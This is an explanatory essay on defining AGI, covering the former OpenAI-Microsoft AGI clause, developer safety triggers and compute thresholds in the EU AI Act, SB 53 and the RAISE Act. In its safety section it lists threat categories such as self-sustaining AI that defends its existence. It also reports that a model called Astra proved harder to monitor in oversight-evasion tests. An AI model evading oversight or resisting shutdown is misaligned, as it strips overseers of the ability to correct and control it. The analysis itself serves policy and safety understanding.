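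Another reply is that the tasks we care about are mostly human ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though it is the best possible agent on average. AIXI would start with no knowledge of roads, whereas a purpose-built driving system starts with a great deal. The driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving, but that wouldn't matter to its passengers.

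This reply supports testing machines on human tasks, but not requiring them to do those tasks the way humans do. It is also weaker when we want machines to do what people cannot. A machine that could follow 10,000 variables at once would be valuable, even though testers would have no adult with that skill to compare it with.

The last reply is that these measures don't provide a criterion for deciding whether a system is generally intelligent. Nobody can apply the universal intelligence formula, so it can't be used to accept or reject a system. The approximations can be run, but they produce a score with no pass mark. The natural way to find out whether a score of 0.46 counts as general would be to give the same test to some people.

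A test can use people to set its standard without measuring how humanlike a system is. Similarly, the Celsius scale originally used the freezing and boiling points of water as its fixed points because water was familiar and easy to find, but the scale works just as well for molten steel.

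## What contracts, safety thresholds and laws use instead

Calling a system AGI usually has no legal consequences. It could have had some under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which for almost seven years gave Microsoft certain rights only until AGI arrived. The companies dropped this condition in April 2026, four months before OpenAI's president said AGI was here. Developers' safety rules and the main AI laws mostly use other triggers, such as a specific dangerous ability or the amount of computing power used to train a model.

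### The original clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract, which became public during Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*). OpenAI's charter uses almost the same wording but refers to "systems", so a group of specialised programs might meet the charter's definition but not the contract's.

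VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. On a plain reading, the clause required a system to outperform people at most kinds of work. No adult does that, so a machine equal to a typical adult would not have qualified. The board could also have accepted a system too early, because it controlled the company that would benefit. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about this. But OpenAI also had a reason to wait, since it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

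### A test of profit

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies added a definition of "Sufficient AGI" to their contract. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's investors were entitled to. The AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method for determining whether it could.

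Microsoft's share of those profits was $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same figure from planning documents from early 2023, when Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. In a report that Willison quotes, the news site The Information put the total for all the early investors at about $100 billion.

Published accounts differ on how the profit test fitted with the original definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra requirement, so a system that outperformed every worker but could not make enough money would fail. The Decoder's later account describes the test as an addition to the clause, with the ability to make that much money being enough on its own to end Microsoft's exclusive rights.

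Whether a system can earn $100 billion is a poor test of its intelligence. Suppose ten companies each had a system that could do any office job. Competition might push prices so low that none of them could ever make $100 billion, and all ten systems would fail the test. A company with a patented program that only designed drugs might pass. The result also depends on the period allowed, because a product that earns $5 billion a year reaches $100 billion in 20 years, and one that earns $25 billion a year does so in four.

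As a commercial term, the test makes more sense. It protected investors from losing their rights before OpenAI had technology that could generate their returns, and nobody had to define intelligence. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, has suggested a different economic test, which is whether the world economy grows by 10% a year. Such growth would be hard to fake, but a general system could exist for years before firms had reorganised enough to produce it.

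### The expert panel and the fixed dates

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) set out what would follow. The statement that replaced these terms, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both published, does not mention AGI at all:

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
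| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including models developed after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
| Rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |

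The panel would have stopped OpenAI from being the only judge of its own claim. It offered protection against a premature claim, but because it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, it offered none if OpenAI built AGI and delayed or withheld the declaration.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that it was also unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The choice of definition could have decided the result. A panel that applied the ten-ability score would have rejected GPT-5 at 57%, while one that applied the profit test would have had to forecast OpenAI's earnings. Large sums depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft reportedly received about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which would be about $8 billion a year on a hypothetical revenue of $40 billion.

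Under the April 2026 terms, the remaining payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's remarks in September confirmed it. The companies now only need to check the date, so they don't have to decide whether any system is AGI. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Using the term now carries less financial risk, because under the earlier terms a formal declaration of AGI could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

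### Dangerous before human-level

At the September briefing, Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. Axios reports that OpenAI had already rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. The rating means that a model could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had slowed the release for more safety testing once it determined that Astra could reach this level, and it limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

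None of this required Astra to match an adult at everything else. For safety, "human-level" is only a rough substitute for the abilities that matter, and a worse one as systems approach those abilities. The lack of a human ability is reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability. A program that cannot follow a film or keep a beat may still be able to break into a power company's network.

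The board game Go provides a harmless example. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones, a plan that a moderately good human player would have noticed. The program was still better than any human player in ordinary play.

*A Definition of AGI* defines several other kinds of AI separately for this reason:

- Pandemic AI can design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
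- Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids.
- Self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- Recursive AI can do all the work of developing much more advanced AI, without human input.
- Replacement AI can do almost every task better and more cheaply than people.

Pandemic and cyberwarfare AI could arrive well before AGI, because they need great depth in only a few subjects. Recursive AI could too, since a system can do AI research without hearing or musical judgement. Self-sustaining AI probably needs more of an adult's abilities, including long-term planning and some form of memory. Replacement AI would almost certainly come after AGI, because it has to outperform people at nearly everything and cost less than they do.

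An AI system could also speed up research greatly before it could replace a researcher. If it does a fraction f of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster (1 / (0.2 + 0.08)). Even if that 80% took no time, research would go at most five times faster, because people would still have to do the remaining 20%. The last few human tasks therefore strongly limit how fast research can eventually go, but a system that could not do any of them might already have changed the field.

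Reaching human level may not be enough for such a change, either, since one more researcher of ordinary ability makes little difference to a large laboratory. A million copies of a human-level system might make an enormous difference, depending on their cost and speed as well as their intelligence.

### What developers watch for

The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly name specific dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have similar lists. Developers revise these documents often, but the 2025 versions show how one can write a trigger for the automation of AI research:

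| Developer | Trigger |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automatic; one sign would be a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
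| Google DeepMind | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost |

Most of these triggers still compare the model with people, but only with people in one occupation, and often at one company. The model does not have to resemble those workers or do anything else they can do. This makes the triggers much easier to test than "human-level", though still not easy. An entry-level researcher in late 2026 works with AI all day, so it is hard to say which part of the work is the researcher's own. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by using 2024 as its baseline.

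A larger weakness is that each company writes its own trigger, runs many of the tests and can change the framework. Aguilera Briones argues that a safety standard written by the firm it regulates is suspect whatever its technical merits, and would check who wrote a criterion, who benefits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. The AGI clause did badly on these checks until the companies added the panel, and voluntary frameworks still do. A trigger about hacking at least gives outside testers something definite to test.

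Any list of abilities can also leave out other kinds of danger. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Being harder to monitor makes a model riskier at any level of ability, and comparing the model with an adult would not reveal this problem.

### Computing power and revenue in law

The European Union's AI Act defines generality without mentioning people. A general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that large would not qualify if it could only transcribe speech, because its range of tasks would be too narrow.

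The EU AI Act places stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act therefore compares a model with other AI systems rather than with humans. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although the developer can contest this and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

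California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, combine computing power with the size of the company:

| Law | Calculations used in training | Developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 | Any |
| California's SB 53, main duties | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million |

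A standard approximation shows where a particular model falls. Training takes about six calculations for each of the model's adjustable numbers and each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed the imitation game, has 405 billion such numbers, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model is above the European figure and below the American one. Neither result shows whether it is intelligent or dangerous. The legislators chose computing power because a developer can estimate it before training, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Measuring computing power also leaves much less to judgement than the AGI clause did.

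However, a limit on computing power can misclassify models in both directions. A huge model trained only on harmless material could exceed the limit, and a small one built for designing pathogens could stay below it. The second error becomes more common as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year for the same abilities, a model that took 10^26 calculations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and would no longer meet the American threshold. California's law requires officials to review the definitions every year, which should help if the legislature acts on the reviews.

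Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger, but it serves to limit the heaviest paperwork to companies that can afford it. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model has fewer duties.

The American laws do consider what a system can do when they define the harms developers must plan for. Under SB 53, these harms include a model giving "expert-level" help with a biological weapon, or acting without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be murder or theft if a person did them. The law uses the comparison with people only to define the harm, and a model could cause that harm without being like a person in any other respect.

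Crossing these thresholds mostly requires a developer to publish plans, assess risks and report incidents. It does not mean a government has approved the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American review before Astra's release was voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

### Why a human standard is still useful

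Most voters have some idea of what it would mean for a machine to do an engineer's job, but few could say what 10^26 calculations can do. A human standard also lasts longer than most alternatives, because the abilities of a typical adult change slowly. Developers can master a benchmark within a year, and better methods change what a system can do with a given amount of computing. A lasting standard helps anyone making a forecast for 2040, who cannot know which benchmarks people will use then.

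The standard is less clear to forecasters than it seems, though. Aguilera Briones cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap must come largely from the wording. The forecasts are now badly out of date, but nothing suggests that people have since become less sensitive to a question's wording.

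There is also a safety argument for keeping a human standard alongside the specific triggers, because a list of dangerous abilities covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. A system that can do nearly everything a typical adult can could probably also commit most of the same frauds, thefts and acts of sabotage, including ones on nobody's list. Developers could therefore treat human-level ability as a sufficient but not necessary reason for precautions. They would still need the trigger for cybersecurity, because a typical adult cannot break into a well-protected computer system.
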